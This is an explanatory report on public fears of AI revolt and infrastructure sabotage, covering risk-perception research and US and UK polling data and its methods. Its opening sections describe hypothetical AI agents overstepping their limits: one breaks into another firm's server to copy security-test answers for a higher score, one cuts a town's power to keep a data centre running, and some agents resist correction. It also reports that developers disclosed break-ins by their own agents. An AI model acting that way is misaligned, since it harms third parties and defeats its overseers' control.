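# Public fear of AI revolt and infrastructure sabotage, and how AI companies communicate risk

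## What people mean by AI revolt and AI sabotage

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed a human mind, such as answering questions in ordinary language, writing computer programs or recognising a face. Fear of AI revolt is the fear that AI systems will act on their own against people, out of hostility or because someone specified their goals badly. Infrastructure sabotage is the deliberate disruption of systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and banking, by an AI system or by people using one. The companies that build the most capable AI systems publicly discuss these dangers in safety reports, joint statements and advertisements, which influence the public's view of the dangers. Risk communication covers what an organisation tells the public about a danger, what it leaves out and when it speaks.

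### Agents, developers and system cards

Many of the systems at issue are language models, programs that companies train on very large amounts of text until they can produce useful text of their own. A chatbot is a language model that exchanges messages with a user, who decides what to do with its answers. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions directly to a computer). For example, a chatbot can explain how to cancel a hotel booking, while an agent can log in to the hotel's website and cancel it. The difference matters for fears of both revolt and sabotage because a program that can operate other programs can do damage without a person taking the last step.

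In this report, a developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model is a customer, though it still decides how much to let the model do. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, safety tests and known faults. Because the developer is writing about its own product, a system card is often the most detailed public source on a model's dangers, but the developer also has a stake in how the model is seen.

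### Four feared events

A warning that AI will "turn dangerous" can refer to at least four events: an AI system acts against people on its own, people use AI to attack others, an AI system causes damage by mistake, or people lose the ability to correct an AI system.

Suppose a firm tells an agent to get the highest possible score on a security test, and the agent breaks into another company's server to copy the answers, which nobody asked it to do. An agent can do this without hating anyone if its goal is worded too loosely and it has the tools to pursue it. In films about robot uprisings, the robots usually hate people as well. The fear of AI revolt covers both cases, with and without hatred.

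Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. For example, a criminal gang might have a chatbot write convincing emails to hospital staff. A nurse opens an attachment, and the gang locks the patient records until the hospital pays. The chatbot did what its user wanted, and the hostile intent came entirely from people. The defences are largely the same as those against any other crime.

AI can do damage by mistake, without hostile intent. For example, a chatbot asked for a recipe that is safe for someone with a nut allergy might suggest one containing ground almonds. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 960 people in the United States that used 24 scenarios, including a request for nut-free recipes. The scenarios drew on publicly reported incidents and covered 12 kinds of failure, with hallucination, in which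 a model presents something false as fact, listed separately from malicious use. Participants widely recognised failures that show in a system's output, such as hallucination, but often did not know of failures that begin with a developer's choices, such as how it collects data. The paper's review of earlier research lists rogue AI among the concerns "yet to be observed", but it was written before the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed break-ins by their own agents.

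Loss of control is when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a bank might hand the blocking of suspicious payments to an AI system and, over some years, let go of the staff who knew the older procedure. If the system then began freezing honest customers' accounts, the bank could not switch it off without stopping all payments, and no remaining employee could repair it. Loss of control is more a condition than an act. It can arise from dependence alone, as in this example, from an agent that resists correction, or from an attacker's program that spreads too fast to stop. If it were permanent and affected all of humanity, it would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

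The phrase "AI attacks the power grid" could describe several different events. An agent responsible for keeping a data centre running might cut off a nearby town during a shortage to do so. Hackers might use a model to find a flaw in a utility's control software, then open the circuit breakers themselves. A careless headline writer might also use the phrase when a forecasting system misjudges demand on a cold evening and the operators who rely on it shut down the wrong lines. The first two are infrastructure sabotage because the disruption was deliberate. The third is an accident, even though it also leaves the town without power. These events also need different remedies. For example, checks on who may use a powerful model would hinder the hackers but would not prevent the forecasting error.

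Survey questions often don't distinguish between deliberate and accidental harm. The questionnaire in *Appendix B* (2019) from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, described one risk as the "intended or unintended consequences" of AI that cause widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment. A respondent thinking of an uprising would give the same answer as one thinking of a software fault. In Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 Alphabetical* (2025), 47.1% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of "Collapse of the Electrical Grid", which could result from a storm or an ageing transformer as well as from sabotage.

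### Dread and unfamiliarity

For decades before chatbots existed, psychologists studied why some technologies frighten people more than others. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in the journal *Science*, drew much of that work together. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards, both for how risky they are and for qualities such as controllability or newness, and then look for the qualities that go with high ratings of risk. In one early survey, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated 30 activities and technologies. Their risk ratings could be closely predicted from how much dread a hazard aroused, how likely they thought a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths they guessed it would cause in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Experts' risk ratings of the same hazards were unrelated to any of the nine qualities in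 the survey.

Slovic concluded that dread and unfamiliarity are better predictors than death counts of how risky lay people judge a hazard to be. *High impact low probability events*, a 2026 review, describes "dread risk" in terms of fear, catastrophic potential and an unfair split between those who benefit and those who bear the danger. "Unknown risk" applies to hazards that are new and hard to observe and whose harm is delayed.

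Dread has held up better than unfamiliarity as a separate factor. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, compared with a few dozen to a few hundred in earlier studies. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were. Another, of 2,360 people, rated them on nine scales, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether they can reason about it calmly. Together, the nine scales accounted for about 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. A single dimension built around dread and deadliness correlated with perceived risk at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The expected second dimension was weak, and ratings of how new or how unknown a risk was belonged at least as much to the first. Two factors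 are therefore probably too simple a model, but the qualities that researchers in Slovic's tradition chose to measure still predict fear very well.

AI was one of the 1,004 items, but Hussain and colleagues finished collecting their data in October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and public opinion has changed a lot since. The case for placing AI high on both dread and unfamiliarity therefore rests on how well it matches the criteria. AI closely matches the criteria for dread. People cannot opt out of what an agent might do to their bank or their water supply, the worst outcomes they hear about would kill many at once, and a handful of companies collect the profits. AI also matches the criteria for unfamiliarity, because the technology is new, its gravest predicted harms lie in the future, and even specialists have trouble tracing why a model produced a given output. *Three Lenses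 on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because failures may be irreversible and catastrophic and the systems are opaque. It also notes that copies of an AI model spread cheaply, whereas fission requires rare materials and complex plants.

The four feared events would not score alike, however. A bad recipe is a familiar mishap that harms a few people at a time. Crime committed with a chatbot's help is still crime, which people have long experience of. Revolt and loss of control have nearly every quality associated with dread. Everyday use may also make AI seem less frightening. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a consistent pattern across technologies, in which people rate the ones they find useful as safer. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot every morning may therefore come to think of AI in general as safe,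 although the chatbot's skill with letters has no bearing on whether an agent could break into a waterworks.

### How a risk signal grows or shrinks

Dread helps to explain why a hazard frightens people who think about it, but not why so many people think about one hazard and so few about another. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for explaining that difference. It began with the puzzle of why events that experts rate as minor sometimes set off enormous public reactions. Its main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. The radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. Conversely, indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt were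 well-documented dangers that drew relatively little public interest.

In the framework, news of a danger is a signal that reaches most people through a series of "stations": the scientists who assess the risk, the institution that manages it, public agencies, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues. People at each station filter the signal, interpret what remains, attach values to it and pass on a new message. The signal may grow or shrink along the way. Kasperson and colleagues named four properties of information that affect this: how much of it there is, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images it calls up (for nuclear energy, a mushroom cloud). They doubted that reassuring statements can undo the effect of frightening ones, even when coverage is balanced.

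People respond partly to what they think an event portends, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck that kills many may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends because people believe they understand trains, but a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm because it suggests that nobody has the technology under control and that worse may follow. Statements and personnel changes also have signal value. When officials resign on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that the managers are hiding something, and when regulators point out that a contaminant is less dangerous than other everyday risks, people may take this to mean that the managers do not care. The effects then spread beyond those directly involved. After Switzerland ordered the destruction of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, worldwide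 consumption of that cheese fell by over 25%, and French producers, who had at first welcomed their rival's trouble, lost sales too.

An AI developer creates the hazard, employs many of the scientists who assess it, decides how to manage it and publishes the findings. One company therefore does the work of several stations in this scheme before journalists report on the risk. Kasperson and colleagues used an older case to show how choices at that early stage can affect what the public hears. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency, under public pressure over food and groundwater, concentrated its assessment of the pesticide ethylene dibromide on those two routes of exposure. The agency knew that leaded petrol also put the chemical into the air, but from the start the press and the public heard only about food and water.

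The 1988 article presents a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaves open whether a full theory would ever predict which risks grow and which shrink. This is a weakness, because a framework that allows both outcomes can fit almost any episode after the fact. Researchers have nonetheless begun to apply it to AI. Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China. They treated hallucination as a risk signal and examined how users' sense of that risk relates to their views of media coverage and the government's performance.

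### Fear as evidence

Kasperson and colleagues thought that a strong public reaction sometimes corrects a technical assessment that is too narrow, and they denied that a "true" risk exists apart from the social process, so by "amplification" they did not mean exaggeration. Experts and the public disagree partly because they count different things. A standard technical estimate multiplies the probability of an event by its magnitude, so a thousand accidents with one death each equal one disaster with a thousand deaths. Lay people, as *High impact low probability events* points out, also weigh catastrophic potential, controllability and threats to future generations. They can therefore consider the single disaster worse without making an arithmetic error.

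Even so, how strongly people fear something is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The Three Mile Island accident caused great fear and probably no deaths, while smoking killed huge numbers of people and caused little alarm. AI would look new, opaque and potentially catastrophic whether the chance of disaster were one in ten or one in a million, so widespread fear of revolt does not show that revolt is likely. It does not show that revolt is unlikely either. Nuclear war is dreadful to think about and is also dangerous, and a psychological explanation of why people hold a belief does not settle whether the belief is true.

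Decades of medical records can help people judge whether the public worries too little about smoking. No comparable record exists for AI revolt, so the evidence has to come from safety tests, a short list of incidents, and arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Much of this evidence reaches the public through AI developers.

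## How many people fear that AI will turn on humans

Between one in six and three in four Americans think or fear that AI could destroy humanity. The figure depends on the question, the answer options and which answers journalists add together. Pollsters rarely ask about AI revolt itself and usually ask about human extinction, which could also result from people misusing AI. One exception is CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, in which most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

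### From answers to a headline

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

The news organisation Politico commissioned a similar poll from Public First, a London research firm, which questioned 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The remaining 15% or so presumably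 had no opinion.

The two polls covered the same public in the same month, but they support four different figures. In one poll, counting only "almost certain" answers gives 17%. Adding "significant" raises the figure to 37%, and adding "moderate" raises it to 63%. Quinnipiac's question gives 73%.

The wording of a poll report matters as much as the number it cites. The Express Tribune rounded 63% up to "about two-thirds". Landymore's headline described a majority as "terrified", an answer respondents couldn't choose. Over a third of that majority had chosen "moderate", and people live calmly with moderate risks of burglary or flood.

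News reports differ on what the 17% were almost certain of. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that they believe AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore reports that they are almost certain it could. Someone can be almost certain that an earthquake could wreck San Francisco without expecting it to happen. If respondents read the question as Landymore did, fewer than 17% expect AI to destroy humanity.

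### Concern and likelihood

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, so its 73% is not the share of Americans who expect AI to threaten human survival. Politico asked about the size of the risk, which is closer to asking what people believe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may still be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at one in three may feel little concern because they have decided that nothing can be done. Quinnipiac's question also doesn't specify whether people should lower their answer if they think the event is unlikely, or report how they would feel about the event itself.

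Questions about concern and questions about likelihood sometimes get similar results. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). When YouGov asked that month how likely various causes were to wipe out humanity, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so.

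"Somewhat likely" is vague, though, and the share falls when the question sets a time limit. In Britain in 2023, YouGov found that the share who counted AI among the top threats to human survival had risen ten points in a year, but the share who thought an extinction event of any kind was likely in their own lifetime had stayed at around 10%. In September 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. "Realistic" is a low bar, since people can apply it to anything that isn't fantasy.

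Two other American polls in 2026 asked more directly about risk or likelihood. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*. In that survey, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, though only 6% named AI among their top two political issues. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll in which ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about several possible consequences of AI's growth. A third saw a "high risk" of human extinction.

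| Poll of Americans, 2026 | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, September | "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument, May–June | extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | "high risk" of extinction | 33% |
| Politico and Public First, September | "almost certain" or "significant" risk | 37% |
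| Quinnipiac, September | very concerned | 38% |
| Politico and Public First, September | at least "moderate" risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The polls in the table agree more than the range from 17% to 73% suggests. Three polls from the autumn of 2026 put the share with a strong form of the fear at 33%, 37% and 38%, while 22% in Politico's poll and 25% in Quinnipiac's saw little or no cause for concern. The scales differ, so part of this agreement may be coincidence. But a reasonable reading is that somewhat over a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, about a quarter dismiss it, and most of the rest are uneasy, with their answers varying according to each poll's wording.

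An Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in October in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The poll question was about priorities, and people can want this without expecting to lose control of AI.

### The middle answer

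More people chose "moderate", the middle option on Politico's scale, than any other level of risk. Some of them had presumably thought about it and judged the risk to be moderate, while others had no firm view and chose the least committal answer. Quinnipiac offered four answers, two on each side, so undecided people had to choose "somewhat" or "not so" concerned or decline to answer. That may account for much of the gap between Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73%.

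Polls about AI in general show more clearly how a middle option affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data. Pew Research Center had asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. The positive share was larger without a middle option. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

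Two Ipsos polls that autumn suggest that many people without a settled opinion of AI lean towards it when a pollster presses them, so it is risky to count them as frightened. In a poll for Reuters that ended on 20 September, 39% of adults said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The remaining half were unsure or did not answer. Three weeks later, in the poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good. The "good" share was 31 points higher than in September, and the "bad" share was 18 points higher. The comparison is rough because the two polls used different wordings and samples.

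Roser's conclusion that more Americans are negative than positive, however pollsters ask, still holds. The ratio of negative to positive answers does not mean much by itself, because it varies from more than five to one in Pew's survey to about four to three in the ABC poll. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, likewise found that many respondents expressed both positive and negative feelings.

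### Random samples and opt-in panels

Even a well-worded question can mislead if the people who answer it don't represent the population. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, so an AI enthusiast and someone who has never used a chatbot both have a known chance of selection. Roser used only surveys with probability samples. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. The other four pollsters survey standing panels whose members they recruited at random, mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses.

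An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, often for small rewards. Some click through without reading, and a few lie about who they are. These responses most distort estimates of rare and extreme beliefs. If nobody in a country believes an outrageous claim, but one panel member in ten answers "agree" or "disagree" at random, the poll will show 5% agreeing. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

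YouGov's panel is open to volunteers, and online polls such as Politico's usually rely on similar panels. Careless clicking can inflate answers such as "almost certain" extinction. If a tenth of Politico's respondents had picked at random among six answers, including "don't know", they would have added between one and two points to each. That could not account for the whole 17%, although careless respondents do not always spread their answers evenly. The strong answers in Politico's poll, at 37%, were close to the 38% and 33% from two probability samples, which is reassuring.

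### Margin of error

Random selection still involves luck, because any one draw may contain too many worriers or too few. Pollsters express this as a margin of error. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where *n* is the number of respondents and *p* is the share who gave a particular answer. Pollsters normally quote the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is widest. For 1,202 respondents, 0.25 divided by 1,202 is 0.000208, the square root of that is 0.0144, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. If a pollster drew such a sample again and again, about 95 results in 100 would land within 2.8 points of the true figure.

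A poll of 1,202 adults can correctly report a margin of error of 3.5 points, even though its sample size alone would give a smaller one. Most of the difference comes from weighting. The people who answer pollsters never match the population exactly, so pollsters count some answers more heavily than others. The Quinnipiac University Poll weights its samples to match the country by region, gender, age, education, race, party and vote in the 2024 election.

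Weighting removes some bias but makes the result less precise. Suppose that under-30s make up 20% of adults but only 10% of a sample. The pollster counts each of them twice and everyone else at eight-ninths. The young people's share of the result then rests on half as many interviews as it would in a representative sample, so a few unusual young respondents can move the total. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which is roughly the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. In this example it is 1.11, which raises the margin of error for 1,202 people from 2.8 to 3.0 points. Adjusting for education, race, party and other traits increases the design effect further. A margin of 3.5 points implies a design effect of about 1.5, so the 1,202 weighted interviews give the same precision as roughly 780 from a simple random sample.

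The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania publishes its adjustment for weighting. Its survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 had a design effect of 1.68, which raises the margin of error from the 2.7 points given by the simple formula to the 3.5 points Annenberg reports. Politico's poll of 2,064 people reported a margin of 2.2 points, exactly what the simple formula gives, so that figure seems not to account for weighting. The formula also does not strictly apply to volunteers, because they are not selected at random.

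A 3.5-point margin of error around Quinnipiac's 73% would give a range of 69.5% to 76.5%. The two September polls could have produced four different headline figures, the highest and lowest of which were 56 points apart. Margins of error don't account for that gap, because it comes from differences in the questions and in how the answers were counted.

### Change since 2021

Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI offers the longest comparison over time. In November 2021, when Pew first asked it, people who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. By June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults, the ratio was more than five to one.

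Pew changed the question's wording after 2021. That year, it began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", giving the recognition of speech and pictures as examples. Later, it asked only about "artificial intelligence (AI)". A person thinking of a program that sorts photographs has less to worry about than one thinking of an AI agent, so part of the rise could come from the wording, although Pew treats the answers as one trend. Even with identical wording, the comparison would have a similar problem, because ChatGPT did not exist in 2021 and the term "AI" now covers much more powerful systems. The question also isn't specific to revolt, so a parent worried only about cheating at school would answer "more concerned than excited".

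YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans, with the same wording, how concerned they are that AI could cause human extinction. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% in a November poll of 1,989 adults. By the end of 2024 it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

Concern then rose again. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. The overall figure must therefore have been well above 36%, unless almost no moderates were concerned.

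Much of the increase may have come in the spring and summer of 2026. In February and March, YouGov asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. Anyone who fears extinction by AI should also fear extinction by a technology, so concern about AI was probably no higher than about 41%. However, people are not always so consistent, and naming a vivid cause can itself raise concern. General feelings about AI had also barely changed. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans in March 2025 to pick words for how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned". YouGov (2026) found the same percentages a year later. The warnings from developers and the news of agents' break-ins came after these polls.

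Small monthly changes deserve more caution. Reuters and Ipsos reported that the share of Americans who saw AI as having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was of similar size, the margin of error on the change is almost four points, so the rise could be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell slightly, from 55% in March to 53% in September.

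### Party, age, sex and use of AI

Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of over 4,400 adults found that 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 were worried that AI threatened humanity's future, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*. In Politico's poll three years later, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's voters.

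Those were different questions from different pollsters, but YouGov found the same reversal when it repeated a single question over several years. Concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. These figures do not show that Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", talked his supporters out of their fear. At most, he may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried along with everyone else.

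The size of the party gap depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Pew's gap was smaller, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. The gap was wider in AP-NORC's poll, where about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The president and his critics were by then arguing over whether to slow down, which encouraged partisan answers. In Politico's poll, 17% of both Harris and Trump voters called the destruction of humanity almost certain. The difference was mainly in "significant" risk, chosen by 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. CBS News found that worry about AI acting on its own did not closely follow party or age.

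Young adults have a more negative view of AI than older adults. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those 40 and older. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. These answers cover jobs, schooling and much else, so they do not show that young people are especially afraid of an AI revolt.

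There is less evidence on differences between the sexes. Politico's poll found concern among both men and women. Men use AI more than women for many purposes. In a June 2025 YouGov survey, 19% of men and 7% of women said they had used it to help write computer code, and 31% of men and 20% of women said they had used it to draft or proofread text.

In YouGov's 2023 survey, frequent users of AI were more likely to fear it than people who never used it, although familiarity seems to calm people about many other technologies. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of adults in general.

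Frequent AI users may have been more worried for reasons other than using chatbots. Few people used AI often in April 2023, and those who did were probably younger and followed AI news, including warnings, more closely. People who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other threats that YouGov listed, so part of the gap may reflect a general tendency to worry less or choose milder answers. The 2023 pattern may no longer hold now that chatbots are ordinary office tools.

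### Britain and other countries

British surveys show a similar unease, though most of it concerns work. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (May 2026), seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects, and one in five thought AI would create civil unrest. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports from the same research that 41% were afraid of AI. Only 24% thought it was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. Because jobs were so prominent in the answers, 41% is a poor estimate of how many Britons fear a revolt. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern was growing.

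Political differences in Britain resemble those in the United States. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more inclined to see the benefits of AI across a range of specific uses, but their study did not cover extinction.

Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with 12,407 respondents across the six countries. A Russian account of it, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, gives the shares who saw such risks as 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. The American figure matches the 48% who wanted to pause AI development, not the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, so the country figures almost certainly measure support for a pause rather than fear of AI.

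## Fear of attacks on power, water, hospitals and banks

Most Americans expect foreign governments to use AI to attack the United States, and most think cyberattacks could disrupt power, water, hospitals and banks. Pollsters have mostly measured these two beliefs separately. In the main AI polls of 2026, they asked about hacking, foreign armed forces or harm to humanity without naming the services an attacker might disrupt, so the polls do not show how many people fear, for example, that someone will use AI to cut off the water.

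### Attacks by foreign governments

The highest figure comes from a 2025 survey by the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that studies technological competition with China. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 87% of Americans thought it "very likely" (43%) or "somewhat likely" (44%) that foreign governments would use AI to attack the US within 20 years. The belief was common across demographic groups.

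The long time limit makes "likely" an easy answer to choose. If the chance of an attack in any one year is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one attack in 20 years is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

When *p* is 3.5%, the result is 51%. A person who thinks an attack next year is very unlikely can therefore consistently think one is likely within 20 years. The headline of Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) matches the 87% but does not include how soon people expect the attacks.

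"Attack" is also a broad word. It could mean a missile that uses AI to find its target, a flood of false news reports before an election, or a break-in to a water utility's computers. A respondent who counted false news could reasonably have thought the attacks had already begun.

Many people who expected an attack also expected AI to improve national security. In the same survey, 41% thought AI would make national security risks worse and 37% thought it would make them better. Only 13% did not call an attack likely, so at least 24% of adults expected both an attack and an improvement. They may have thought that AI would help defenders too, since more respondents expected it to improve the detection of military threats than to reduce it. Support for developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons was 39%, but it rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed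 them first.

The same partners surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, while trust in AI stayed low.

Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) describes a February poll of 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. The poll measured how concerned people were about AI dangers, rather than how likely they thought those dangers were. It found that 53% were very concerned about other nations using AI for military purposes against the US. Between 53% and 56% were very concerned about each of the five other dangers listed, including misinformation and government surveillance. The percentages are nearly the same for very different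 dangers, so many respondents were probably expressing a general distrust of AI.

### AI in charge of water, electricity and gas

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, asked about infrastructure more directly several years earlier. In polls with the Harris Poll, it asked how concerned people were about AI "determining the actions of core infrastructure", with water, electricity and gas as examples. MITRE (2023) reports that 77% were very or somewhat concerned in October 2021 and 63% in November 2022. Each poll had just over 2,000 respondents, so chance could account for only about three points of the 14-point drop.

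That question was about AI running a waterworks, not attacking one. A respondent might have worried about sabotage by hackers taking over the controls, or about problems that aren't sabotage, such as the system misreading a sensor or the staff forgetting how to work the pumps themselves.

Americans were also asked about AI "being used for malicious intent", which is closer to misuse. Over that year, concern about this fell only from 82% to 78%, while concern about AI controlling vehicles fell from 76% to 64%.

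The public probably became more worried after the 2022 poll, which was taken a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) reports that only 39% of adults believed AI was safe and secure in July 2023, down nine points from November 2022. The 2022 answers, like Pew's 2021 figures, also concerned much weaker systems than today's.

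In the 2022 poll, Generation Z respondents were 15 to 20 percentage points less likely than baby boomers to be concerned about AI in vehicles and core infrastructure, though more than half were still concerned.

### Which services people think are vulnerable

In February 2024, MITRE and Harris polled 2,046 adults online about the security of infrastructure in general, according to Industrial Cyber's *MITRE-Harris poll reveals US public's concerns over critical infrastructure and perceived risks*. The published results do not mention AI as a cause of the danger. MITRE's *Protecting Critical Infrastructure Is Essential* reports that 81% were worried about the safety and security of the country's infrastructure and 78% were concerned about cyberattacks on it. 64% also believed that American infrastructure was among the safest in the world, so at least 45% must have been worried about its safety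 and security while holding this belief. The two views are compatible if these respondents thought other countries were even worse protected.

| Service | Vulnerable to cyberattack | Among the three whose loss would most affect daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | 78% | 54% |
| Energy | 76% | 69% |
| Financial services | 76% | 53% |
| Healthcare | 75% | 44% |
| Water and wastewater | 73% | 57% |
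| Transportation | 72% | 22% |

The first column of figures hardly varies. Few people know how well a bank protects its computers compared with a waterworks, and many respondents probably applied one general opinion about hackers to the whole list. The second column varies much more because people know from experience what they rely on every day. Energy came first, perhaps because a long power cut also stops pumps, card payments and phone masts. Healthcare came fifth, although an attack on a hospital can kill. The question was about the respondent's own daily life, and most people do not need a hospital on most days. Respondents could also choose only three services, so those who left out healthcare did not necessarily think it unimportant.

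About half of the respondents (51%) were not confident that the country was prepared to recover from an attack. MITRE tests infrastructure for weaknesses and manages a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security, so it has a professional interest in public concern about attacks. But its results fit those of Chapman University, which has no such role. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 55.9% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of cyber-terrorism, the fourth most common fear, and 54.5% were afraid of polluted drinking water.

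In the next survey, in spring 2026, two fears about AI ranked above cyberterrorism. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Fear of economic harm could include an attack on the banking system, but it could equally mean mass unemployment or a stock market crash. The new ranking does not show that fewer people feared cyberterrorism than before, because a fear can drop down a list when others rise past it.

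These older figures matter for interpreting the 2026 AI polls. Someone who already worried about hackers in 2024 would probably also see a high risk of "AI hacking" in 2026, even if they didn't think AI had made hacking worse.

### Human attackers or AI acting alone

In the October ABC poll, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The Pulse of NH reports that majorities in all parties and age groups shared this view. In the same poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, so at least 40% of adults saw a high risk of hacking but not of extinction.

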